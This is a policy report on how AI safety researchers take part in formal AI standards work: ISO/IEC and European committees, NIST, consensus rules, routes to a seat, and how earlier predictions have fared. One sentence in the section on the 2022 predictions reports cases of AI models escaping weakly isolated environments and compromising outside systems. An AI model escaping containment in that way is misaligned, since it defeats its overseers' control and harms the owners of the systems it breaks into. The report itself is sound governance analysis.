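# AI Safety Researchers in Formal Standards Development

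## What formal standards are and who writes them

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity or its results, so that many people can apply them repeatedly. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* gives the example of a standard, adopted by many countries, that fixes the ratio between the sides of an A4 sheet. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, reproduced in NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), also requires that the text come out of consensus and that a recognised body approve it. Much of what people ordinarily call a standard, such as a profession's ethics or a company's house rules, meets neither condition.

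Several committees now write standards for artificial intelligence. Some of their members, and some of the people who write documents in the hope that a committee will use them, are mainly concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. In this report, "safety researchers" means these people and their organisations, whatever their discipline, and includes lawyers as well as machine-learning scientists.

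### Processes, tests and thresholds

Some standards, called process standards, describe how an organisation should work. Outside AI, they set out good practice in food factories. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation manages AI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes standards of this type as requiring the organisation to assign roles, run risk processes and keep improving them. These requirements do not specify how a particular model must behave.

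A test-method standard describes how to measure something, such as the lead in a sample of food, so that different laboratories testing the same thing get comparable results. It does not define what result is good enough. In AI, ISO/IEC 4213 covers performance metrics for tasks such as classification, and the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing includes two parts on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults.

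A performance threshold is the level a product must meet to pass, such as the maximum parts per million of lead allowed in food. Thresholds are rare in AI, but the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed types of risk. It also bars any data source in which more than 5 percent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a concern fairly far from catastrophic risk. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated it, considers it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures.

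European AI standards will probably contain few such numbers. In the guide *Standard Setting* (2022, last updated July 2025), Pouget, Holtman and Emborg point out that food safety experts can draw on decades of experience with stable products, while the AI systems that European law covers are too varied and too new. They expect standards to describe a process and leave the verdict to expert judgement. NIST's ranking of topics suggests a similar limit. NIST considers terminology and some test methods ready for standardisation, says that test datasets need more scientific work first, and lists interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) among the topics that still need significant foundational work.

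### The organisations

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards for worldwide use. Their members are national standards bodies, which appoint experts, send comments and vote. The two organisations run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI and gives each country one vote. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) counted 17 standards and reports from SC 42 and 27 more in progress. Two years later, NIST said that much of the activity in AI standards was taking place there. Other bodies also write AI standards, including the IEEE Standards Association, which works through its own members instead of national delegations.

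Within a committee, working groups of experts draft the documents. A project leader manages each document, and a project editor may maintain the text and edit it as the group instructs. Both must set aside their national positions in these roles.

The recognised European standards organisations are CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It writes the standards that the European Commission has requested to support the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. According to the Commission, the request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and advisers but do not draft the standards.

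JTC 21 prefers to reuse international texts where they fit. But the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, and the European Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 has different goals and definitions, so it asked for a new standard. A safety researcher who gets a good clause into an SC 42 document therefore cannot assume it will carry over into European law.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency, though partly because of its name it can be mistaken for a third body of the same type. Most of what it publishes on AI is voluntary guidance. The main example is its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which NIST developed with more than 240 organisations in an open process, but without the formal procedure and approval that make a standard. In the American system, government is one stakeholder among many,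 and the nonprofit American National Standards Institute is the umbrella organisation for a large number of mostly sectoral bodies. NIST staff also contribute to SC 42 like other experts, for instance as editor of a planned data format for reporting AI incidents. Formal standards have also cited the framework, so NIST guidance can become part of them indirectly.

### From proposal to publication

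The procedure varies between bodies, but the ISO/IEC sequence is typical. The current edition of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rules for all their technical work, sets it out. "Participating members" are the national bodies that have signed up to take an active part in a committee.

| Stage | Document | What happens | Time and threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee explores a subject that may be too immature for a project | Lapses after 24 months without a proposal |
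| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks by default; two-thirds in favour, and normally four or five members must name experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | A working group writes the text | Until the group agrees |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment and the group revises | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | National bodies vote and comment on a complete text | 12 weeks; two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
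| Approval | Final draft | National bodies vote yes or no, with no further technical changes | 6 weeks; same thresholds as enquiry |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Within 6 weeks |

On this full route, the default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, not including the time needed to write and revise drafts. Committees can shorten the process by skipping the committee stage, and a draft that passes enquiry without technical changes goes straight to publication. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though this deadline can be extended once by up to a year.

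European standards for the AI Act go through much the same drafting, enquiry and formal vote. The Commission first issues a request and, after publication, assesses whether the standard meets it.

Committees can also publish lighter documents. A Technical Specification suits a subject still under development and can contain requirements. A Publicly Available Specification responds to an urgent market need and passes by simple majority, but within six years it expires or becomes another type of document. A Technical Report only informs, and cannot contain requirements or even recommendations. The type of document therefore matters when judging a contributor's record.

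A first edition comes up for review within five years of publication. The committee can decide to revise it sooner, and the revision then goes through the drafting and voting stages again.

### What consensus means

ISO/IEC Guide 2 defines consensus as general agreement, with no "sustained opposition" on matters of substance from any important part of the interests involved. The process must also try to take account of all views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, reproduces this definition and includes a note that consensus need not imply unanimity.

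The ISO/IEC rules let the committee's leaders decide, case by case, who counts as "an important part" of the interests concerned. Opposition is sustained only if it appears in the minutes of a meeting, persists, and is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. If the leaders judge that it comes from too small a part of those interests, they record it and carry on. If they judge that it qualifies, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed. The objector can appeal but has no veto, so a lone expert from a safety nonprofit who objects to a weak clause has a right to a hearing but little more.

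National votes follow different rules, which allow a minority to stop a document. Suppose the only votes on an enquiry draft come from 24 participating members. The draft passes with 18 in favour and 6 against, but fails with 17 in favour and 7 against because the votes against exceed a quarter, even though 17 is more than two-thirds. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments. An objection that one expert could not press in a working group carries far more weight once several national bodies adopt it as their reason for voting no.

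The need for agreement also affects what goes into the text. Pouget and colleagues write that a European working group may leave out a very controversial passage, even if the standard then no longer covers everything the Commission asked for.

### How a voluntary document acquires force

A standard published by ISO or CEN is not binding in itself. As Kerry explains, governments can make it binding by adopting or adapting it into law and regulation.

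In the EU, a standard becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect when the Commission has requested it, assessed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities and courts then presume that a product that complies with the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Use of the standard is voluntary, but a company that relies on its own reading of the law has to show that its reading is right. Following the standard is likely to be cheaper for most firms, which gives its wording a weight close to that of the law itself.

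Voluntary standards can also become binding through purchasing, when a government agency or private customer writes one into a supplier's contract. According to NIST (2019), US law and policy encourage federal agencies to adopt voluntary consensus standards instead of government-unique ones wherever possible. Certification makes it easier for private customers to require a standard, because an outside auditor checks an organisation against it and issues a certificate. OIML's *International Standards on AI* lists ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Such a certificate provides evidence about the organisation's management but little about how dangerous any one model is.

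Even when no statute mentions a standard, courts may also use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though a judge is free to disagree. World Trade Organization rules treat differing national standards as possible barriers to trade and encourage governments to use international ones, so text agreed in SC 42 can end up in many countries' rules.

### Codes of practice and company frameworks

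Under the EU's AI Act, a code of practice is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with particular duties. The European Commission facilitates the drafting, which takes place outside the standards bodies. The code most relevant to catastrophic risk is the GPAI Code of Practice of July 2025, for providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission says such codes are similar in purpose to harmonised standards, but that only the standards confer a presumption of conformity.

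A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models. The developer writes and approves the policy and can rewrite it without outside approval. The policy is therefore quick to change and specific to the company's models, but no competitor, regulator or independent expert has had a vote on it.

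The harmonised standards now in preparation cover high-risk AI systems, a legal category defined largely by use, such as hiring or education. But the models that most worry safety researchers fall mainly under the code and the company frameworks, which have weaker legal effect.

### Why their participation is in question

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider to reduce the remaining risk of a high-risk system until it is "acceptable", and another article adds that this judgement must take account of the state of the art. The Act does not specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, or how to estimate it. Pouget and colleagues list these among the questions a standard could settle. People who have spent years thinking about how AI systems fail might reasonably want to help write that standard.

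They also have reason to doubt that the answer will be good without them. Participation is open in principle, but by default nobody pays the experts for their time, and critics say that well-resourced technology companies dominate the process. Pouget and colleagues report this criticism but don't measure the companies' dominance, and two of them work for organisations with an interest in the matter, Holtman at the AI Standards Lab and Emborg at the Future of Life Institute. Kerry, a former general counsel of the US Department of Commerce, thinks better of the existing system, which he credits with weeding out unsound proposals. He too wants wider participation in AI standards, and suggests that foundations pay for civil society groups to join important projects. But he expects that most outsiders will still lack the skills or resources for active membership, and proposes intermediary bodies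 to act on their behalf. If he is right, a safety organisation has to ask whether it has the skills and resources to do the work properly, and whether the documents it can influence concern the risks it exists to reduce.

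## The early arguments for taking part, and how they fared

The argument that safety researchers should join standards committees is older than the AI Act and the current generation of chatbots. Peter Cihon made the case at length in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), while a research affiliate at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Three other authors renewed his call in 2022. These texts contain several predictions that can now be checked.

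### Cihon's case for standards

Cihon worried mainly that governments, which were publishing national AI strategies, would compete for AI developers by offering light regulation. The possible harms ranged from biased systems to threats to human survival. He set aside the idea of a new global authority because he thought campaigners outside government achieve more when they work through institutions that states already accept. ISO, IEC and IEEE were already writing AI standards, and companies and governments around the world had adopted their earlier standards in other fields.

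He thought standards could build trust between rivals. States and laboratories that agree on little can still settle modest matters in a committee, such as definitions and measurements, and then build on them. His precedent was the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a framework agreement that led to the enforceable Montreal Protocol.

Trust also depends on what laboratories know about each other, but Cihon warned that publishing an advanced system could be dangerous, and that in future even reporting what current systems can do might be. A laboratory that publicly commits to a particular standard tells its rivals something about its practices without giving away its models. He called this "partial openness". It works only if the rivals can believe the commitment, which is one reason much of his report concerns enforcement.

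He also expected standards to spread a focus on safety to the many laboratories that he said had advanced ambitions but no such focus. Part of this would come from the requirements themselves, for example that a system fail safely, and part from habit. If a software package makes a researcher fill in a safety checklist before she can train a model, she has to think about the risks wherever she works.

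Standards also make an industry more efficient, which people worried about AI might see as a reason to stay away. Cihon accepted that easier deployment would draw more money into research, and that some readers would fear a faster race. He replied that the committees would have this effect whether or not safety researchers attended, so it was better for them to attend and add safety requirements. That answer is reasonable if their presence changes the text. Cihon inferred that it would from the general design of the committees. He argued that experts on a committee help write the rule, while those who testify to a legislature only give advice.

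### Where he expected the market to fail

Cihon divided standards by the incentive to follow them. Some, such as the Wi-Fi protocol, are largely self-enforcing, because a device that departs from the protocol cannot connect to the others. Others, such as pollution standards, need an outsider to reward compliance or punish violations, because a factory that ignores them saves money while its neighbours suffer the pollution. Game theorists would call the first case a coordination game and the second a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting even though all would do better if everyone cooperated.

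Safety standards mostly resemble the pollution case. Customers, insurers, regulators and government buyers can supply the outside pressure, but Cihon observed that pressure is harder to apply the further the standard is from a sale. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can demand that it meet a standard, but no customer can make that demand of a laboratory experimenting on an unreleased model. World Trade Organization rules would not help either, since they cover products and the processes directly related to them. He concluded that a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to appear "without concerted effort from the AI community".

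Cihon's main evidence that companies will accept costly standards was ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. By 2017 more than 360,000 certificates were in force across 171 countries, even though certifying one facility could cost more than $100,000. But certificates only measure adoption, and Cihon wrote that the standard had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems. He expected AI standards to be a partial solution too.

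### What he asked researchers to do

In 2019 the leading AI developers took little part in developing standards. Of those Cihon looked at, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that mirrors SC 42, and none sat on the British one. He thought the AI research community had the expertise and money to influence standards, but lacked timely information about the committees and knowledge of how to work in them.

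He therefore asked laboratories to train or hire people for this work, and researchers to join their national committees and seek appointment to the international working groups. Associations with members in several countries, such as the Partnership on AI, could apply to become liaisons, which can comment and propose new work but cannot vote. Researchers could also write a specification outside the committees and have it adopted later, as Adobe did with the PDF format.

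He thought the most valuable place to start was probably SC 42's work on the robustness of neural networks, but even there the document in preparation was a Technical Report, which cannot contain requirements. He said that participation at this stage would mainly build careers and institutional knowledge for later standards.

Cihon sketched two of those later standards. One was a safety process for research. It could begin as a checklist where researchers record exactly what the system is meant to do, what they have done to make it robust, and how they will check it. It could later grow into certification, with stricter practices for riskier projects and perhaps real-time monitoring of large amounts of computing hardware. The other was a common way to measure what AI systems can do, which governments could use in future agreements. He compared it to the ISO standards for measuring greenhouse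 gas emissions, and noted that the underlying science had to come first.

### The joint submission to NIST

Two months later these ideas went to the US government. A February 2019 presidential order had required NIST to plan how federal agencies should engage with AI standards, and NIST asked the public for comments. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019) submitted comments with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. Two researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also contributed.

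The submission repeats Cihon's point about markets. The groups argued that if NIST judged the need for standards by what companies asked for, it would miss the areas of safety research that the market does not reward. They therefore asked for federal funding for this research and a national testbed within NIST, where academics and companies could use government data and computing power to develop measurements. They also suggested that the government announce in advance that it would write standards into procurement contracts, including requirements about safety during research and development, so that companies would have a commercial reason to help write good standards.

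They offered NIST five ideas for standards:

- certificates that developers had trained a model to withstand hostile or unfamiliar inputs
- a scale for how explainable a system is, and to whom
- a shared vocabulary that lets systems explain their behaviour in the terms of a field such as finance or medicine
- a process for safe research and development, including Cihon's checklist
- machine-readable declarations, for instance of the side effects that the designers had considered

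Much of the science behind these items was new. The certificates drew on papers from 2017 and 2018, and the declaration of side effects drew on work from 2019. The groups said that safety needed further fundamental research, so at least some of the list was a proposal for research as much as for standards.

Most of the text concerns American leadership, fair access to foreign markets and trustworthy products. The danger from advanced AI takes up a few sentences about increasingly capable systems that "could pose serious risks". That emphasis may have been sensible for the audience, but it also means an agency could follow much of the advice without doing anything specific about catastrophic risk.

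### The 2022 argument

In 2022, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing in a personal capacity, made the same case and explained more fully how a standard gets into law. They were concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Their broad plan was to find the technical measures that make catastrophic failure less likely and then ensure, for example by law, that the most advanced developers use them.

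Legislators seldom know enough to write such measures themselves. In the United States, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, informal networks of industry experts first converge on good practice. A private standards body then turns part of it into a standard. If the government later passes a suitable regulation, it can refer to that standard instead of writing its own requirements, and ISO or a similar body may harmonise the result between countries. The EU often passes a general law first and then uses standards to fill in the detail.

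They argued that governments rely on standards and would probably go on doing so. As evidence they cited the draft AI Act, a joint US-EU statement on AI standards, and hints from the US Federal Trade Commission that companies might need to follow independent standards to comply with existing law. They did not claim that relying on standards was the best way to regulate. The process is slow, the public has little say, the many industry employees on the committees may capture them, and a single standard can cost hundreds of dollars to read.

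Early advocates of taking part saw uses for standards even without a law. Critics could measure developers against a published minimum, and auditors would have something to audit against. US antitrust law also gives some protection to genuine standard-setting, so competing laboratories can work together on safety in standards bodies with less legal risk.

O'Keefe and colleagues suspected that existing standards bodies would not, by default, deal adequately with transformative AI. They thought too few people concerned about it sat on the committees, and doubted that the bodies' structure and procedures suited the problem. They presented no study of any committee to support this, but recommended that someone carry one out.

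If the suspicion was right, there was a reason to hurry. Reforming a standards body or building a new one would take several years, and anyone who discovered a reliable way to make AI systems safe would need a working committee to turn the discovery into a standard. So they urged researchers to join existing committees right away, partly to learn how the committees work, but cautioned that researchers' time is very valuable.

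They also described the new body they would want if existing ones fell short. Its rules and leadership would keep it focused on transformative AI. It would write and revise standards very quickly, publish them free of charge, and state how much each one reduces the worst risks. It would also need accreditation from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for legitimacy. Its standards would require an honest effort to find and fix problems beyond those listed, so a company could not call its system safe just by completing a checklist.

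Cihon replied in the comments that a dedicated body could well make sense, in part because standards rarely change practice among those at the forefront. He suggested it could be set up through the Joint Development Foundation, which gives groups a ready-made legal structure for writing specifications. He also asked whether safety experts supported the practices that O'Keefe and colleagues considered nearly ready for standardisation, and proposed a recurring survey to find out.

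### Karnofsky's call for case studies

Both arguments relied heavily on comparisons with other industries. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, offered to pay people at least $75 an hour to examine such comparisons properly, by default for up to 50 hours per study. The studies were to cover how standards in other fields began, who wrote them, how auditors checked them and whether they worked. He wanted studies of failures as well as successes, and gave the example of the credit ratings that missed the risks building up in the financial system.

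Karnofsky had in mind an AI standard under which a company would test whether a model could do something dangerous and, if it could, hold the model back until specified safeguards were in place. Companies might sign up voluntarily to protect their reputation, please their staff or get ahead of regulation. Their public promise would then be hard to go back on, and governments might later turn the standard into law. Developers' frontier safety frameworks now have much the same conditional form.

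He did one small study himself, on farm animal welfare, based on a conversation with a specialist. The specialist thought that the first version of a standard matters a great deal, because those who revise it try to keep the support of roughly the same companies. The specialist also gave much of the credit for recent adoption to activists, including protesters who took no part in writing the standards. This is one person's opinion, but it counts against the assumption that influence comes from sitting on the committee.

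One objection to the call, which applies to AI standards in general, was that nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful system is safe. A member of JTC 21 replied that a committee can handle this. If the experts cannot agree on how to show that a type of system is safe enough, no system of that type can comply with the standard. However, a company could still bring such a system to market through other legal routes under the AI Act, and the working group might leave out the disputed passage.

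In 2024 Karnofsky published a list of about 40 case studies, covering nuclear safeguards, drug development, aviation, the Basel banking rules, the Forest Stewardship Council and the precautions against possible life from the moon during Apollo 11. He wrote that he had found the studies informative but was releasing the list without the reflections he had hoped to write. The list gives newcomers plenty of material but no overall answer to the questions he had posed, such as whether voluntary standards tend to shape later law.

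### How the predictions had fared by late 2026

Some claims in these texts were guarded, and O'Keefe and colleagues often wrote "we suspect". The wording below is a little firmer.

| Prediction | Made by | Result by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law will lean on technical standards | O'Keefe and colleagues | Right for high-risk AI in Europe, mostly not for frontier models |
| The market will not produce safety standards for research | Cihon; Center for the Governance of AI | Right so far |
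| Safety researchers will have too small a presence on committees | O'Keefe and colleagues | Probably right, but hard to measure |
| Some safety practices will soon be ready to standardise | O'Keefe and colleagues | Too optimistic for frontier AI |
| Standards can change faster than law | O'Keefe and colleagues | Doubtful in Europe, where the law came first |
| Existing bodies may fall short, so a dedicated one may be needed | O'Keefe and colleagues | Others now want one too, but it was still only a plan in late September |

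The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, relies on harmonised standards, as O'Keefe and colleagues predicted. This was a fairly safe prediction, since the draft of the Act already relied on them. But the prediction has been less successful for the rules they cared most about, those that bear on existential risk. For general-purpose models, the EU has so far relied on the GPAI Code of Practice, although the Act allows harmonised standards to replace it later.

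In the United States, six large companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Some governments still expect standards to matter. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies have agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. It is unclear how anyone will enforce the agreement, and the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed it.

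Cihon's prediction about research has held up better. In October 2026 around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for industry-wide standards on how to contain models with advanced hacking abilities. They addressed organisations that develop or test such models, the kind of activity Cihon thought the market would neglect. According to Report, the letter followed cases in which AI models escaped weakly isolated environments and compromised outside systems. Company safety frameworks are only limited evidence against the prediction, because each firm can rewrite its own.

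It is harder to say whether safety researchers have too few seats. O'Keefe and colleagues gave no figures, and a membership list would not show which experts worry about catastrophe. The work is unpaid, so few safety researchers probably take part, but some were already involved when the 2022 argument appeared. Its readers pointed to Tony Barrett, who with colleagues had sent NIST detailed guidance on high-consequence risks for its AI Risk Management Framework.

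O'Keefe and colleagues were too optimistic in 2022 when they thought that a number of fairly concrete safety measures could become standards "in the near future". Work on a framework for the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems, including cyber and biological threats, was only starting in 2026, when ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* invited companies, academics and civil society to take part. INCITS, the committee that also houses the US counterpart of SC 42, is hosting the work. Some testing practices, such as red-teaming, reached the international committees earlier, but NIST does not yet consider interpretability ready to be standardized.

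O'Keefe and colleagues expected standards to change faster than regulation because standards involve less legal and bureaucratic overhead. The harmonised standards for high-risk AI were still in preparation two years after the EU passed the law they support. The prediction was about updating standards, though, so nobody can test it on these until there is a first edition to revise.

Neither Cihon nor those who made the 2022 argument appear to have set up a dedicated body, and several related projects do other work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) looked at how government institutes could contribute to standards that other bodies publish. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who had commented on a draft of the 2022 argument, founded a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026. It campaigns for independent safety audits of the leading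 AI companies, according to Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). AVERI is not a standards body, though auditors need standards.

The companies themselves have come closest. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's proposed name and its model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan as saying that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Karnofsky named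 FINRA as a promising subject in 2023, but his public list contains no study of it.

Such a body would have the narrow focus that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted, but it would also carry an obvious risk of the industry capture they warned about, since three of the companies that would have to follow its standards are founding it. The scientists who wrote in October want an international body instead, because they consider the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient. That body would set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents, which it would eventually publish.

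## Choosing a committee and getting a seat

Early advocates urged researchers to join standards committees, and there are now more committees to choose from. A nonprofit with two or three staff can probably follow only one or two properly. Before choosing, it should ask whether anyone will have to comply with the finished document, whether it covers frontier models, whether its text can still change, and whether outsiders can take part.

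### Four tests for a venue

A standard's force comes from law or from customers who insist on compliance. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards and heard that few companies had adopted the international ones, though companies were starting to use ISO/IEC 42001. In some industries, a few dominant buyers can make their suppliers get certified. Roberts and Ziosi think this is harder in AI because general-purpose models go to customers in many sectors, and no group of buyers has that much power.

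An AI standard may not suit frontier models. ISO/IEC TS 12791, for example, deals with unwanted bias but does not focus on large language models, and Roberts and Ziosi question how far it applies to them. They say many existing standards were designed for narrower systems that classify data for a single task.

Timing can rule out a committee that passes the other tests. JTC 21's draft on quality management was open for enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, as Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone who joined in spring 2026 had missed the main round of national comments. JTC 21's public work programme shows the stage of each project, but Pouget and colleagues warn that its dates may not match the committee's confidential plans, so it is safer to ask a current member.

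People who get a seat on a committee still have to learn how it works. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop, so a novice could spend half a project or more learning. That is a good reason to join at the start of a project, or to hire someone who has done the work before.

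The table applies the four tests as of October 2026.

| Venue | Legal or commercial force | Frontier models in scope | Draft still open | Access for an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SC 42 | Some: governments may adopt its texts, and buyers may ask for certificates | Partly, but many texts assume narrower systems | Varies by project | Through a national standards body or a liaison |
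| JTC 21 | Strong, once the Commission has cited the standard | Only as part of a high-risk system | Closing for the first standards | Through a European national body, a liaison or a stakeholder organisation |
| ETSI | Recognised by the EU, but CEN and CENELEC lead on the AI Act | Varies by project | Varies by project | Organisations join directly |
| IEEE | Weak, unless a law or contract refers to the standard | Partly: one project, P3419, covers the evaluation of language models | Varies by project | People and organisations join directly |
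| NIST | Voluntary, though formal standards cite its work | Yes | While NIST is taking comments | Easy to comment |

None of these venues does well on every test. JTC 21 has the most legal force, but its current work is on high-risk systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat. The Commission may request standards for other parts of the Act later, so the value of a seat on JTC 21 depends partly on future work. NIST works more closely with frontier models, but companies are free to ignore its guidance. Its work with CAISI includes voluntary agreements that give it access to frontier models before release for evaluations related to national security, according to NIST (2026).

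The INCITS project on frontier risk, which is not in the table, may currently be the best match for people worried about catastrophe. ANSI invited outsiders to join only in June 2026, so the text is probably still at an early stage. However, the finished framework would be voluntary.

Industry is also well placed in the project. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI companies support, has publicly backed the work, and its *Our mission* describes support for standards development as part of its mandate. INCITS's *AI* page lists people from Google, Microsoft and Accenture among the committee's officers. But the project has also drawn interest from at least one research centre with a long record on these risks, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley. The Center co-signed the 2019 submission to NIST, and ANSI's programme for a July 2026 panel on the framework included it.

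### Which countries should write frontier standards

In 2024 Kristina Fort compared three groups of countries that could jointly write standards for frontier AI, each involving government AI safety institutes. Her paper, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, rates each group on responsiveness (its speed and willingness to revise), legitimacy (how widely people would accept its standards), and expertise (technical knowledge).

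| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive, as in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

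The Seoul signatories are the EU and ten countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore. Fort expects a small group of like-minded governments to agree quickly, and their safety institutes would supply the expertise. But she thinks other countries, especially China, might see the process as illegitimate, and existing standards bodies might resent the competition.

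The United States and China have many experts who know AI and the standards process, and a common standard could make competition between them less dangerous. Fort gives this group a middling score for legitimacy because the talks would probably happen in private and leave out most other countries, along with industry and civil society. China might also be reluctant to join a forum made up mostly of American allies, so she suggests the two countries could work alone. She sees American suspicion of China's role in international standards as the main obstacle.

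SC 42 has the broadest membership. ISO is trusted, but its procedure is slow and it normally reviews standards only every five years. Fort gives a low rating to the expertise of SC 42's members, the national standards bodies, which are generalists and depend on advice from people in their own countries. That leaves them open to industry capture, and she suggests that safety institutes could become their main advisers on AI.

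These ratings are Fort's judgements, and she could not test the first two because neither group was writing standards together. Her example for SC 42 is also odd, since she notes in the same paper that NIST lists interpretability among the topics that need more scientific work. Political conditions have also changed, and NIST now describes part of its AI work as assessing "adversary AI systems", which fits poorly with writing standards jointly with China.

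SC 42 already exists, and nonprofits have a way to take part in it. Governments would have to set up the other two groups, so outsiders could probably influence them only through a safety institute or ministry. Fort also suggests that the Seoul group could later submit its standards to SC 42, in which case experience on SC 42 would still be useful.

### Ways in

Most people start at their national standards body, by joining the committee that follows the international or European work. Membership usually costs money. Ordinary members can influence their country's vote and comments, but members whom the committee appoints as experts help write the text and decide what to do with other countries' comments.

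The choice of country can matter because each country has one vote in SC 42. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies use their foreign offices to place experts on several national committees. A small nonprofit cannot match that, but one with staff in two countries can choose the committee that has more room for them. JTC 21 takes its national experts from European bodies, so joining the US committee does not lead to a seat there.

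Organisations that work across borders can seek liaison status instead. Cihon suggested this in 2019 for the Partnership on AI, which now has a liaison with ISO/IEC's AI committees, as does the engineering consortium MLCommons. According to Smith, 17 organisations have partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. These organisations can comment at the enquiry stage but cannot vote.

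EU law also gives a special position to certain European organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers or the environment. According to Pouget and colleagues, some of these organisations can take part without joining a national committee, and they receive some EU funding. None of these categories is for groups concerned with catastrophic AI risk, but such a group could offer its expertise to an organisation that already has access, such as the consumer organisation ANEC. JTC 21 also has a task group on inclusiveness, which tries to involve people who would otherwise be absent.

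Someone without an employer in the field can join IEEE as an individual. Some national standards bodies have a membership category for people who work alone. Germany's DIN charged self-employed members 309 euros in 2025.

Researchers can also comment without a seat. National bodies run public consultations on European drafts, though these can be hard to find. One reader of Smith's post, who was outside the CEN process, had to ask him where to see the draft. In the United States, NIST is writing "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can later take up. It started this pilot in March 2025, partly to widen participation, and has asked for comments on the outline of a draft about testing AI. Organisations could also email ideas or host a listening session, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025). Another route is the NIST consortium, which had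 more than 280 members before NIST renamed it.

These options cost little, but some civil society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that nothing short of full participation would give them meaningful influence. Their doubt seems reasonable, because working group members decide which comments to accept.

### The rules that come with a seat

Experts in JTC 21 are not allowed to reveal what their working group is discussing or what its unfinished drafts contain. A safety researcher who finds a dangerous gap in a draft therefore cannot publish the finding or show the passage to a colleague outside the committee. A funder has to trust much of what a grantee reports until the draft reaches enquiry. Roberts and Ziosi note that even then, many standards bodies do not disclose who proposed a standard or helped write it.

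Confidentiality also affects the use of AI tools. ISO and IEC have updated their guidance for committee members on using AI, which covers confidentiality, data protection and intellectual property, according to ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026). Anyone planning to summarise a draft with a chatbot should read the guidance first.

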